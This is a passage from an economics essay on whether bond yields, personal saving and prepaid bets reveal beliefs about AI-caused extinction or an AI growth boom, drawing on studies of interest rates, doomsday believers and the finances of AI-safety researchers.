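The model is much less useful for detecting fear. Raising the chance that the AI would kill everyone from 0% to 100% increased the rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%. After fifteen years of 30% growth, people would be about 51 times as rich, and with *σ* at 1 an extra dollar would do them 1/51 as much good as it does now. They would therefore have almost as little reason to save for that future as for one in which they were dead. Rates of 6% would have shown that investors expected something enormous, but not whether they feared it.

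Chow and colleagues also checked whether real rates follow growth in practice, using professional forecasts of ten-year growth from up to 89 countries. Among countries with inflation-linked bonds, real rates were about 0.6 points higher when expected growth was one point higher. In a larger sample, where they estimated real rates by subtracting forecast inflation from ordinary bond yields, the difference was only 0.2 points. When they looked at changes over time instead of levels, real rates rose by an average of about 0.5 points for each one-point rise in expected growth. At that ratio, a jump in growth from 2% to 30% would raise real rates by about 15 points instead of 28, which would still be a large increase.

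But the paper's data come from economies growing at ordinary speeds, and expected growth explained at most 27% of the variation in rates and usually less than 10%. The paper had no comparable data for extinction and relied on studies of how individuals save when their own lives are in danger. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) cite a 2026 version of the paper that makes the same argument about growth and extinction.

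Real rates have since risen a good deal. On November 23, 2026, the US 10-year real yield was 2.78% and the 30-year was 3.19%, according to *US-Anleihen* (2026), an article on the German investor site aktiencheck.de. The 10-year yield's record high is 4.41%, set in January 2000. Matthew Klein notes in his newsletter The Overshoot that real rates also rose during the productivity boom of the 1990s, as the equation predicts.

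The 30-year rate is about 1.6 percentage points higher than at the end of 2022. In Chow and colleagues' model, a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043 adds 1.1 points and a 45% chance adds about 3. AI could explain the whole rise if investors ignored it in 2022 and now put the chance at about 25%.

Interest rates may have risen for more ordinary reasons. Chow and colleagues themselves thought that inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy probably caused an even larger rise during 2022. Inflation was high again in late 2026, at 3.8% in October, and traders expected the Federal Reserve to raise its rate in December, according to *US-Inflationsanleihen* (2026). *Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) shows that most of the rise in 10-year yields since February 2026 was in real rates rather than in compensation for future inflation. Growing expectations of AI could explain this, but so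 could tighter monetary policy or heavy government borrowing.

### Why a frightened market might look calm

Low interest rates do not rule out fear, because not every danger raises rates. The prospect of a disaster that people would survive tends to lower them, since savings are worth more to someone who has been ruined. Chow and colleagues accept this and limit their claim to extinction, but investors who worry about AI may fear both kinds of disaster.

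Suppose *σ* is 1, so that halving a person's consumption doubles the value of an extra dollar to him. Investors see a 5% chance that humanity will die out next year, a 5% chance that consumption will halve, and a 90% chance that nothing will change. If bonds still pay after the lesser disaster, the average value of a dollar repaid next year is

0.05 × 0 + 0.05 × 2 + 0.90 × 1 = 1

This is exactly what it would be worth if there were no danger, so the interest rate would not move even if investors saw a one in ten chance of catastrophe.

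Uncertainty about growth also lowers rates, because people save in case things go badly. In the simplest case, it lowers the real rate by the variance of growth divided by 2*σ*². With *σ* at 1, a standard deviation of 10 percentage points lowers the rate by half a point, and one of 30 points lowers it by 4.5 points. Investors who expected AI to speed up growth but had little idea by how much might therefore push rates up less than the headline example suggests.

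Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" is not really one thing. Chow and colleagues discuss a related exception, which they credit to Philip Trammell. If growth keeps bringing new kinds of goods, people may always have something they badly want to buy, and an extra dollar may stay as valuable as before. The same could happen if people cared only about being richer than their neighbours and everyone got richer together. In either case, the prospect of extinction would still raise rates but the prospect of a boom would not, so low rates would be evidence only that people don't expect extinction.

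Investors also have little to gain from correcting bond prices that don't reflect the risk of extinction, for the same reason that an ordinary bet on extinction fails. They could bet on rising rates by selling borrowed long-term bonds and buying them back later for less. Chow and colleagues estimate that a fund of long-term inflation-linked bonds would lose roughly 60% of its value if rates rose by three points. But the pessimist benefits only if other investors become frightened and push rates up while he still has time to spend the profit, and rates might never rise if AI killed everyone overnight.

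Chow and colleagues reply that someone who refuses the trade for this reason must believe both that the end will come suddenly and that investors won't see it coming. They add that a pessimist can gain by borrowing at today's low rates even if other investors never come to share his view. That is true, but such borrowing moves the market only if pessimists hold a large share of its wealth. Chow and colleagues describe asset prices as, crudely, a wealth-weighted average of investors' views. Suppose people with 2% of all wealth see a 10% risk of extinction each year and everyone else sees none. The average risk is 0.2%, which would raise the real rate by about 0.2 percentage points. The 10-year real yield moved by more than that in ten days in November 2026, from 2.63% to 2.92%, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026), so the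 effect of a few very frightened investors would not be visible.

Yudkowsky objected that Covid had shown someone can be right about an event and still not know what interest rates will do. A trader who foresaw the pandemic and reasoned that people in danger save less would have bet on higher rates. But in early 2022 the US 30-year real rate was −0.4%, well below its pre-pandemic level. Chow and colleagues argue that 30% growth would be a large enough change to outweigh other influences on rates. That may be true of the boom itself, but until it arrives, rates reflect only investors' estimate of its chances, and other influences can easily outweigh a small chance.

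Most investors may never have thought about extinction. Chow and colleagues doubt that markets would miss something so important. They mention that shares in lithium producers rose 461% after the United States announced hydrogen bomb tests in 1954, even though lithium's role was secret. They also estimate that a three-point rise in long-term real rates would change the value of US government bonds by about $1 trillion, a lot of money for traders to overlook. But nobody profits from extinction the way buyers of lithium shares could profit by selling them.

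Ignorance was a better explanation in 2022 than it is now. Christensen and Rudebusch report that Federal Reserve policymakers have been debating how AI will affect interest rates. Yet when Halperin recorded the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026) in March, he was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations had not shown up in rates.

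### What happens to bonds when a new AI model comes out

Because the level of rates has many causes, Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, looked at how rates changed when investors learned something new about AI. The July 2026 version of their paper covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They tracked yields on ordinary and inflation-linked US government bonds from 30 trading days before each release to 30 trading days after it.

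Yields fell, on average by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and were still lower six weeks after the release. The fall began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because outside testers already had some of the models. To test whether this was a coincidence, Andrews and Farboodi measured yield changes around 5,000 sets of random dates. After correcting for testing many bonds at once, they found about a 4% probability that chance would produce a result as extreme as the real one over the 15 days on either side of a release. Over 30 days on either side, the probability was 13%, too high to rule out chance.

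They then sorted the releases by whether forecasters on Metaculus had moved their expected date for general AI earlier or later. Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases after which forecasters expected general AI sooner, and did not change clearly around the other 13. An earlier version of the paper used only 15 releases, according to MIT Sloan, and yields fell in that sample too. Andrews and Farboodi also analysed the 2025 releases separately and found the same fall, though with less precision, so it was not confined to the period they first studied.

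Under the simple equation, yields should have risen if good news about AI had made investors expect faster growth or fear extinction more. Taken literally, with *σ* at 0.5, the fall in yields means that the average release lowered either expected growth by about 0.05 points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or boundless plenty) by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, that adds up to 1.5 points for growth or 2.9 points for the chance of an extreme outcome.

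Andrews and Farboodi find these numbers surprisingly large, and the level of yields is another reason to doubt them. Thirty falls of a tenth of a percentage point add up to about three points, yet the 10-year real yield was about 1.8% in November 2025, slightly higher than at the end of 2022. Either something else pushed yields up by about as much, or the releases mattered less than the average suggests. Oddly, neither the S&P 500 nor the shares of Nvidia, which makes the chips for much of the industry, moved much around the same dates.

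One test of whether fear of extinction moves bond prices compares an ordinary bond with an inflation-linked bond that matures on the same day. Suppose the ordinary bond costs $60 and the inflation-linked bond costs $80. If investors start to see a 10% chance that humanity will die out before the bonds mature, both prices fall by 10%, to $54 and $72, and their ratio stays at 0.75. A change in the ratio must therefore have some other cause. Around the AI releases, the ratio did change for bonds with about nine years or more left, so a change in the fear of extinction can't fully explain the price changes.

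When Andrews and Farboodi's paper first appeared, Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) answered its title question with "No". Andrews and Farboodi now conclude nearly the opposite, that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, because the prices of bonds with no direct connection to AI move when new models come out. Both readings fit the same fall in yields, and which is right depends on who buys the bonds and why.

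Caleb Maresca's model, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), shows how a boom could lower interest rates. In the model, AI shifts wealth towards people who own risky assets such as shares. People who don't own them may expect to lose their wages, so they save more and buy safe bonds. In his main scenario, growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. If he is right, low rates could reflect investors' fear of losing their income to AI rather than a fear of being killed by it.

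Andrews and Farboodi discuss two other explanations. The gains from AI may go mostly to rich people, who save much of what they get and so have more to lend. Or faster growth may improve the US government's finances and make its debt safer. They doubt the second explanation because the cost of insuring against a US default did not change much around the releases.

Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, found that yields fell after the release of models that companies kept on their own computers, as in all 30 cases above, but rose after the release of models that anyone could download. Investors who feared extinction might well be more alarmed by a model that nobody can recall. But free models could also raise yields by spreading the gains from AI more widely and speeding up growth.

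## Do people who expect the end borrow, spend and stop saving?

A few very frightened people would hardly move the bond market, but their fear should show in their own finances. In a postscript to his announcement of the bet with Colbourn, Caplan wrote that he had never met a pessimist about AI who claimed to be "massively borrowing in order to maximally enjoy their final years". He argued that they obviously would be if they took their own view seriously.

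Colbourn is a partial exception, since he had borrowed against his cryptocurrency and was seeking much more money from optimists. But he wanted it mainly for his campaign, not to enjoy his final years.

As a similar test, Grilo has suggested on the Effective Altruism Forum asking people with extreme views whether they are trying to borrow so they can give more to AI safety. One reader answered that fraud is bad. Jason, who had earlier advised Colbourn to try a bank, replied that it isn't fraud if the borrower intends to repay if the world survives, and would be able to. He thinks every contract lapses if humanity dies out, so there is no shame in leaving a debt unpaid for that reason.

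### Believers with a date

*The economics of faith* (2016) reports the closest thing to an experiment on this question. Harold Camping, a Christian radio preacher in California, had announced that the world would end on May 21, 2011. Shortly before that date, Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues offered some of his followers a choice between $5 immediately and a larger sum, up to $500, about four weeks later. They made the same offer to Seventh-day Adventists, who also expect Christ to return but do not set a date.

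Almost all of Camping's followers took the $5, even when they could have had $500 by waiting. Most of the Adventists were willing to wait for far less than $500. A follower who compares the two sums and puts the chance of the end at *p* should take the $5 only if 500 × (1 − *p*) is less than 5, which means *p* is above 99%. Impatience can't plausibly explain turning down a hundredfold return in a month. Distrust of the researchers probably doesn't explain it either, because the Adventists had just as much reason to doubt that the money would arrive.

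The experiment involved only a few dozen people, and none of them risked more than $500. Giving up $495 for a prophecy is much easier than selling a house. Augenblick and colleagues also offer another explanation for the choice, based on Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of eternal reward outweighs any earthly sacrifice that belief requires. A follower who feared losing her place in heaven if she wavered might refuse $500 even if she privately gave the prophecy much less than a 99% chance. Her refusal would show that her faith was worth more to her than the money, but not necessarily what she expected to happen on May 22.

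The economist Art Carden issued a challenge like Caplan's to other Christians on Econlib (2013). He suspected that many prophets of doom "don't even believe themselves deep down", since people who warn that oil is running out don't rush to buy oil futures. He wondered why people who expect the Rapture, when Christ will take believers up to heaven, don't sell the right to take over their houses and churches once they have gone. One commenter said he would gladly sell his if Carden could find an atheist who would buy. An atheist thinks the right will never take effect, so he has no reason to pay for it.

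Another commenter makes Christians an offer that is nearly a prepaid bet. He will pay half the value of a house today and take possession in ten years. If the house keeps its real value, the repayment multiple is 2, and the house is the collateral. Anyone certain that the Rapture will come within ten years should accept. But several of Carden's readers pointed out that Christians don't claim to know the date, and one added that "soon" could mean anything to a God who took thousands of years to send the Messiah. On that view, a Christian who accepted would risk losing the house for half its value.

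### Nuclear fear and saving

During the Cold War, many people feared a catastrophe with no predicted date. At the end of 1983, 52% of Americans told Gallup that the chance of a world war within ten years was at least 50%. By 1989 the figure was 29%. The economist Joel Slemrod expected such fear to reduce saving.

Slemrod tested the idea in three ways. *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War* (1986) added measures of the perceived threat to a standard equation for saving in the postwar United States. One was the setting of the Doomsday Clock, on which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* shows how close it thinks the world is to catastrophe. *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving* (1990) compared nineteen countries. *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (1992), written with Russett, compared individuals, using telephone surveys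 from April and October 1990. All three found that greater fear went with less saving.

The first two tests are weak. The *Bulletin* moved the clock only about ten times between 1947 and the mid-1980s, and other things that affect saving changed at the same time. In the early 1980s, for example, the clock was close to midnight while the United States was in a deep recession. Countries differ in pensions, taxes and the age of their people as well as in their fears, and nineteen countries are too few to separate the effects of all these.

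Russett and Slemrod's survey is better evidence. People who thought nuclear war likelier were less likely to be saving and more likely to be running down their savings. They also planned to save less relative to what they were already saving. The link remained after Russett and Slemrod allowed for many demographic, economic and psychological differences. But they measured fear and saving in the same people over a few months, so something they did not measure, such as a bad year at work, could have caused both. Nuclear war also differs from extinction in that people may survive it. Someone who expects to survive may save more for the aftermath, or less because he thinks his bank will be destroyed.

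In the discussion of Lermen's proposal to bet on AI policy, a reader repeated a question from X about whether people who worried about nuclear war were hypocrites if they made no extreme financial decisions. Slemrod's results suggest that if the fear affected their behaviour, it made them save somewhat less, which Caplan would not have noticed by asking who was borrowing massively.

### What a 30% chance changes

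Suppose a woman has $100,000 to spend over the next two decades. She cares equally about both decades, and her well-being in each rises with the logarithm of what she spends in it. Assume that the world ends after the first decade or not at all, and that her savings earn no interest. If she puts the chance of the end at *p*, she does best to save (1 − *p*)/(2 − *p*) of the money for the second decade.

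The last column of the table gives the highest real interest rate that someone with a steady income, who would otherwise spend the same amount in each decade, should pay on a ten-year loan.

| Chance of the end within ten years | Amount kept for the second decade | Highest real rate worth paying |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $50,000 | 0% |
| 30% | $41,200 | 3.6% |
| 50% | $33,300 | 7.2% |
| 90% | $9,100 | 26% |
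| 100% | $0 | any rate |

A 30% chance of the end reduces her savings by less than a fifth, and certainty reduces them to nothing. If her well-being rose with the square root of her spending, she would save about $33,000 at the same 30% chance, a third less than if she saw no risk.

The effect on borrowing is also small. A loan that costs 6% a year above inflation is a bad deal for her, even though she thinks there is a 30% chance that she will never repay it. If she also discounts later money at 2% a year, the highest rate worth paying rises only to 5.7%. Caplan's "obviously" is right for someone who is 90% sure of doom within a decade and can borrow at 10%, but wrong for someone who puts the chance at 30%, even though that person has good reason to worry about AI.

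Retirement saving is more sensitive to these beliefs because the money is spent later. Suppose someone thirty years from retirement sees a 30% chance that the world will end in the next ten years. If the yearly risk stays the same, the world has a 34% chance of lasting until they retire. If the danger passes after ten years, the chance is 70%. Two people who agree about the next decade can therefore reasonably save different amounts for retirement if they disagree about the risk after that.

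### What people worried about AI do with their money

Kokotajlo has described doing roughly what Caplan says pessimists never do, on a much smaller scale. He said his views on AI were why his family had not paid off its student debt and why he had financed a car over the longest period available instead of paying cash. He had not looked into larger loans because he found the idea of researching them off-putting, but he would have taken $10,000 at low interest if someone had offered it. Keeping low-interest debt and avoiding high-interest debt makes sense for someone in the middle rows of the table. Plenty of people who never think about AI do the same, so we can connect his car loan to his views on AI only because he gave them as the reason.

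Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a decade above 50%. In an interview published in October 2026, he said he was not saving for retirement, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings, Fearing Technology Could Wipe Out Humanity* (2026). He had already discussed his retirement saving with the Atlantic for Wong's *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (2025). Soares has a 401(k), a US workplace pension account, from his time at Google, and hasn't paid into it for ten years. His decision not to save elsewhere is better evidence that his forecast affects his saving, because employees pay into a 401(k) out of their wages and he no longer works there. If the risk stayed at 50% per decade, he would have a one in eight chance of living another thirty years, and very little reason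 to save for his old age.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, puts the chance of human extinction by AI within a hundred years at 99.9% unless humanity fundamentally changes course. Yet he saves as much as he can for retirement, according to Dagens PS's *AI-experten sparar inte till pensionen*, a Swedish report on Business Insider's interviews with six AI safety experts. He said he does not want to be poor in the remaining 0.1% of cases.

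Yampolskiy's 99.9% risk over a century is about 50% per decade if spread evenly, so he and Soares may see nearly the same danger in the next ten years. Yet Soares saves nothing, while Yampolskiy saves all he can. Yampolskiy's 0.1% is the chance that humanity lasts a century, but his savings are useful if it lasts through his own retirement, which on his view is much likelier. This is a better reason to save than the one he offered. But the risk of extinction alone can only lower the amount worth saving, however much he fears poverty, so it can't explain why he saves as much as possible.

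Fear that AI will leave them alive but unemployed can lead people to save more. Adam Gleave, who heads the research organisation FAR.AI, told Business Insider that AI had led him to save more because he might later struggle to earn a living. About half of his investments are in broad global share funds, and he has bought shares in companies that could profit from AI, including the chipmakers Micron and SK Hynix. If AI turns out to matter little, he reasons, he will lose money on those shares but have many years of work to earn it back.

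Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, had also stopped paying into his 401(k) by the time Marketplace published *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution* (2023). Unlike Soares, he still intended to save, but he wanted his money where he could reach it because he thought a war or some other AI disaster was fairly likely in the long run. Pension contributions alone would not reveal this difference between the two men.

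Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia who studies AI, and his wife Sharon come nearest to spending while they can. She told Marketplace that she had been frugal all her life but they were taking an extra, very expensive holiday that year. They could afford it partly because they were not saving for their children's college. Joshua Clymer, who worked at Hendrycks's centre, had left Columbia University halfway through his degree and doubted that he would return. A degree is a kind of saving, since students give up time and money now for higher pay later. Clymer feared extinction, but he also expected AI to replace most jobs within twenty years, which alone would make the degree a poor investment.

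Extreme optimism can also lead people to stop saving. Elon Musk has predicted that AI will create such abundance that people won't need to save for retirement. Schrager (2026) rejects this claim as contrary to basic economics in *Musk Is Wrong About AI and Retirement*. According to Dagens PS, Olivia Mitchell, a pensions researcher at the Wharton School, said that a richer society need not share its wealth with everyone. If she is right, someone who stops saving because of Musk's prediction could end up with no wage and no savings.

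All these people chose to talk about their money, and journalists had reason to pick those with unusual habits, so we can't infer from their stories how common such habits are among people who fear AI.

### Why so little borrowing?

People who expect the end don't borrow more partly because lenders won't let them. In the exchange with Grilo, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, raised the familiar objection that a borrower who spends a loan can't repay it, and thought that people could borrow only a tiny amount against their future wages. He knew of no loan that would let someone benefit substantially from predicting doom. Credit limits explain why nobody borrows massively, but well-paid people in technology can borrow more than a tiny amount, since they could take out a large personal loan and repay it over several years. Credit limits also don't explain why someone like Kokotajlo never looked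 into how much he could borrow.

Many of these people may not want to spend more on themselves. The reader who told Grilo that fraud is bad had taken a pay cut of at least $100,000 in 2022 to work on reducing the risk from AI, and had also increased personal spending. That reader thought there were already too few good projects to give money to, so borrowing to donate would achieve little. David Krueger, who fears that people could lose control of advanced AI as early as 2026 or 2027, says he has turned down lucrative jobs in the AI industry and decided not to have children. These sacrifices are much larger than the interest on a loan. They are stronger evidence that people sincerely hold the belief than a lack of debt is that they don't, although people also accept lower pay for interesting work and the respect of their friends.

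Reputation matters most to pessimists who campaign in public. If the world survived and a well-known pessimist couldn't pay his debts, his critics would talk about it for years. This is a reason not to borrow more than he could repay, but he could still take out a loan that his salary would cover.

The remaining possibility is Caplan's, that pessimists think the risk is lower than they say. This is hard to test on people who put the risk at 30%, because their finances should look almost normal even if they are sincere. It is easier to test on someone who claims to be 90% sure that everyone will be dead within ten years. If he has a secure job and wants a more comfortable life, but is hurrying to pay off a low-interest mortgage, he probably thinks the risk is lower than 90%.

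## What does a prepaid bet reveal about what the two sides believe?

A pessimist may have reasons to accept a bet on the end of the world besides his belief that the end is likely. He may be impatient, or unable to borrow elsewhere. He may expect high returns on his investments, doubt that he will ever repay, or want the publicity. Pensions and mortgages can also have many explanations. The bet seems more precise because the break-even formula turns its price into a probability, but anyone who treats that probability as a measurement of belief has to consider the pessimist's other possible motives.

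### Who would accept the 2017 terms?

Suppose someone offers Anna and Ben the terms that Yudkowsky accepted in 2017: $100 now, in exchange for $200 plus inflation after thirteen years if the world survives. Neither can borrow elsewhere. Anna thinks there is a 5% chance that the world will end within the thirteen years. She expects to earn much more later in life, so she discounts later money at 7% a year. The debt costs her 0.95 × 200 / 1.07^13, or about $79 in today's money, so she gains $21. Ben puts the chance at 60% and values money in thirteen years as much as money now. He expects to repay $80 on average, so he gains $20. The bet is worth almost the same to both of them, though Ben thinks the end of the world is twelve times as likely as Anna does.

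On the other side, Carl and Dora each have $100 that would grow to $129 in a safe bond. Both think they have a 90% chance of collecting the $200 if the world survives, so in that case they expect about $51 more from the bet than from the bond. Carl puts the chance of the end at 1%, so he expects to gain about $50 by choosing the bet. Dora puts it at 40% and still expects to gain about $30. Dora could even bet with Anna, and an observer who knew only the terms would call Dora the optimist, although she thinks the end is eight times as likely as Anna does.

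Economists call the general problem state-dependent utility, because a dollar may be worth more to someone in one state of the world than in another. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, illustrates it with a surgeon, Mr. Smith, whose wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. He thinks the chances are even, but she doesn't know that, so a decision theorist offers him bets on the outcome to find out. If nothing would matter to Mr. Smith after her death, he will pay nothing for a bet that pays only if she dies, and the theorist concludes that he is certain she will survive. If each dollar would be worth half as much to him after her death, the theorist concludes that he puts her chance of survival at two in three.

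An ordinary bet on extinction fails in the same way as a bet with the Mr. Smith who no longer cares about anything. Prepayment solves that problem, but Anna still resembles the Mr. Smith who enjoys each dollar half as much, because she expects to be richer in 2030 and owing $200 then would bother her less.

Offering people more bets does not solve the problem. According to *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021), even if we knew every choice a person would make between bets, those choices would fit any belief if we assumed suitable values for money in each outcome. Baccelli lets us conclude only that a person who cares what he gets in some outcome must think it possible. If Yudkowsky had haggled to owe $200 instead of $300, we could be sure only that he thought humanity had some chance of lasting until 2030.

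That standard is too strict for practical purposes. We know roughly how impatient people are, and we can often find out what a bettor earns or owns, so many of the possible explanations are far-fetched. But several modest ones can add up. The table below shows the lowest chance of the world ending at which a hypothetical pessimist should accept Grilo's terms of receiving €10,000 now and repaying €20,000 after 3.67 years.

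| What else affects his decision | Chance of the end he needs to break even |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% |
| He discounts later money at 5% a year | 40% |
| He values the publicity at €4,000 | 30% |
| He sees a 10% chance that he won't repay even if the world survives | 44% |
| All three | 7% |

None of these numbers is extreme, but together they lower the figure from 50% to 7%. If he also expected his investments to more than double, and would otherwise have to sell some to raise the money, he should accept the bet even if he saw no danger.

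### Colbourn's reasons for betting

Colbourn gave his reasons in the comments under *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*. In one comment he called signalling his major motivation, and in another he wrote that the main benefit was making doom less likely. These are compatible, because he hoped the attention would persuade people and the advance went to PauseAI. He also expected high returns on his investments, but said this was not the main reason.

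Most of these reasons don't depend on his forecast for 2028. A campaigner who expected AI to kill everyone in 2040 would have had nearly as much reason to want attention and money for PauseAI in 2024. The bet is therefore good evidence that Colbourn thinks AI is dangerous. It is much weaker evidence that he sees a 50% chance of the world ending before the debt comes due, and the main evidence for that belief is his own statement.

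Colbourn had hoped for an accelerationist opponent who would bet that AI posed no near-term threat. But accepting the optimist's side of a prepaid bet doesn't show that someone is sure of survival. Dora would accept it at 40%, and several readers who were worried about AI volunteered to bet against Colbourn. An accelerationist who took the bet for its 21% return would have shown mainly that he trusted Colbourn to pay, and one who refused might only have distrusted him. A hostile opponent could still have helped Colbourn by publicizing the bet to people who don't read the Effective Altruism Forum.

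### Does publicity spoil the evidence?

One commenter on Grilo's post thought it slightly bad for people to make public bets that lose money on average, present them as statements of belief, and hope to recover the loss through publicity for their cause. Another agreed that this makes it harder to tell what people think from their bets.

The critic considered a 2023 bet by the technology investor Balaji Srinivasan an even worse example. Srinivasan staked $1 million against a single bitcoin, predicting that a bitcoin would be worth $1 million by June 17. His opponent, James Medlock, had offered to bet $1 million that the US dollar would not go into hyperinflation. Srinivasan conceded before the deadline. At the price of about $28,700 that Unlock Blockchain reported, he could have bought nearly 35 bitcoins with his $1 million. If his prediction had come true, they would have been worth about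 $35 million, while the bet would have left him with his stake and one bitcoin, or $2 million. Someone who believed the prediction could expect to make far more by buying bitcoins, so the bet made sense mainly as advertising.

Colbourn replied that he did not expect to lose money on his own bet, because he saw a 50% chance of never having to repay and expected his investments to more than double. This answers the charge that he expected a loss, but explaining why he preferred the bet to a cheaper loan also requires counting the publicity.

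Other commenters thought the publicity was a good reason to bet. One said the huge discussion under the post was evidence that the bet had served Colbourn's purpose, even if he could have found much better odds. Another welcomed the bet as a public demonstration of what both men believed.

A public commitment can be informative if a sincere person expects to lose less by making it than an insincere one does. Suppose the advance goes to charity, and the pessimist considers only the €20,000 he will owe if the world survives, not the good the donation does. He expects to pay €2,000 if he puts the chance of the end at 90%, €10,000 if he puts it at 50%, and €19,000 if he puts it at 5%. If the publicity is worth €12,000 to him, he should bet only if he puts the chance above 40%. If it is worth €25,000, he should bet whatever he believes, so his acceptance reveals nothing about his beliefs.

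Which group of commenters is right therefore depends on the size of the stakes. If a bet ten times as large attracts only twice as much attention, the publicity is worth €24,000 and the possible debt is €200,000, so only a pessimist who puts the chance of the end above 88% should accept. Colbourn's offer to bet up to $250,000 would have been better evidence of his beliefs than the €10,000 bet, if anyone had accepted it and had a way to make him pay.

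Small bets reveal much less about what the two sides believe. In the discussion of *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, a reader asked what a large bet achieves that one of $50 against $250 does not. The reply was that small bets allow "cheap signaling", while larger ones force people to be at least a little more serious. In a comment on Caplan's 2017 announcement, Silas Barta similarly mocked the idea that people could prove their sincerity about the weightiest matters with sums trivial relative to their income. A public figure might well pay $200 for the attention alone, and Yudkowsky had warned readers not to treat the bet as his considered view.

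Publicity can also hurt the pessimist later. If the world survives, his critics can point to the bet he lost, and people may listen to him less just as the danger he feared is approaching. Someone who expected the danger in 2040 should worry about this more than someone who expected it in 2028. A campaigner's willingness to bet publicly on an early date is therefore some evidence that he takes that date seriously, unless he didn't think about what would happen afterwards.

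### Why the optimist always seems to win

If people are still around in January 2030, Caplan will have won both of his bets on human survival. Nobody will ever see him lose one, because under his terms he wins if even one human is left on Earth. Grilo and bruce could lose while other people survived, but only after a catastrophe.

To see how much such a record is worth, suppose that on each of 200 planets, an optimist and a pessimist bet on whether people will survive until 2030. The risk of extinction by then is 5% on 100 of the planets and 50% on the other 100. People survive on 95 of the low-risk planets and 50 of the high-risk ones, and the optimist wins on all 145. A survivor who doesn't know which kind of planet he is on should now think there is a 95 in 145 chance that the risk was low, or about 66%, up from 50% when the bet was made.

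Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given evidence, extends this to any starting point. Survival multiplies the odds in favour of the 5% forecast by 0.95/0.50, or 1.9. Someone who was 90% confident in the 50% forecast started with odds of 9 to 1 in its favour. Survival reduces these to 9 to 1.9, which leaves him 83% confident in it.

The factor depends heavily on which forecasts we compare.

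| Forecasts of the end by the deadline | Factor in favour of the lower forecast if the world survives | Confidence in the lower forecast, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million and 5% | 1.05 | 51% |
| 5% and 50% | 1.9 | 66% |
| 5% and 90% | 9.5 | 90% |
| 5% and 99% | 95 | 99% |

Survival is strong evidence against a forecast of near-certain doom. It barely favors Grilo's estimate of one in ten million a year over a forecast of 5%, because survival was very likely under both. It also isn't evidence against someone who expected the danger to come later. David Condon, another commenter on the 2017 bet, thought a technological singularity could plausibly end in doom, but he expected Caplan to win because he thought a singularity was unlikely before 2030.

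Winning several of these bets is little more evidence than winning one, because the same event decides them all. Someone who multiplied the odds by 1.9 for each of the four published bets would get a factor of 13, when the right factor is still 1.9. A reader named Brandon made this point to Caplan by saying he could bet ten economists of the Austrian school, many of whom fear inflation, $100 each that the dollar would not hyperinflate before 2030. He would win $1,000 and still have no right to boast of a perfect record. Ted Sanders suggested that Caplan's real skill was finding people willing to make bad bets.

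Caplan's wins on other subjects don't settle the matter either, because he may be an excellent judge of elections and prices without being a good judge of AI. As Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* explains, a superforecaster's 17% chance of a ceasefire is useful because the same person has given 17% odds to hundreds of other events, and roughly 17% of them have happened. Nobody has a comparable record of forecasts about the end of the world.

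Some people think even 1.9 is too high, because only survivors can look at the record. *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* argues that people much like us who lived in a far more dangerous environment would have seen nearly the same history as our ancestors did, so past false alarms are not strong evidence about new dangers. The person who made the argument later worried that it was "too clever". On the strictest version of this view, the factor is 1, and we would learn nothing about the risk from surviving until 2030.

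The anthropic shadow is the idea that survivors underestimate such risks. *Against Anthropic Shadow* concludes that the ordinary calculation is probably fine, but acknowledges a high chance of having missed something.

The ordinary calculation seems right for these bets. Caplan and Yudkowsky were both alive in 2017, and their forecasts gave different chances that they would still be alive in 2030. Similarly, if a man survives one round of Russian roulette with a six-chamber revolver that was equally likely to hold one bullet or five, he should be 83% sure that it held one, even though he could never have observed his own death. But the choice between the two views makes little practical difference here, because any factor between 1 and 1.9 is weak evidence.

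### How to measure belief better

Impatience distorts short bets less than long ones, so the bettors could make a one-year bet and renew it every January. Changes in the multiple would then show whether the pessimist was becoming more worried.

Asking the same person for his highest acceptable multiple at several dates is even better. Let *m*ₜ be his multiple for a bet of *t* years, *h*ₜ the risk he sees in year *t*, and *d* his discount rate. If he would spend the advance and has no other way to borrow, then

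*m*ₜ / *m*ₜ₋₁ = (1 + *d*) / (1 − *h*ₜ)

The left side is how much more he is willing to owe for one more year. The table applies the formula to four invented quotes.

| Length of bet | Highest multiple | Interest for the final year | Risk in that year if *d* is 2% | Risk in that year if *d* is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.06 | 6% | 4% | 1% |
| 2 years | 1.17 | 10% | 8% | 5% |
| 3 years | 1.45 | 24% | 18% | 15% |
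| 4 years | 1.69 | 17% | 12% | 10% |

Whichever discount rate is right, he thinks the risk of catastrophe is about 14 percentage points higher in the third year than in the first. His first quote shows that he won't pay more than 6% for the first year, so his discount rate can't be above 6% if it is the same every year. With a discount rate between zero and 6%, the risk he sees in the third year is between 14% and 19%. A single three-year quote of 1.45 could have come from someone who saw no risk and discounted later money at 13% a year.

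The method works because the risk the pessimist sees varies from year to year. If it were constant, the interest rate would be too, and his quotes would look just like those of an impatient person who saw no danger.

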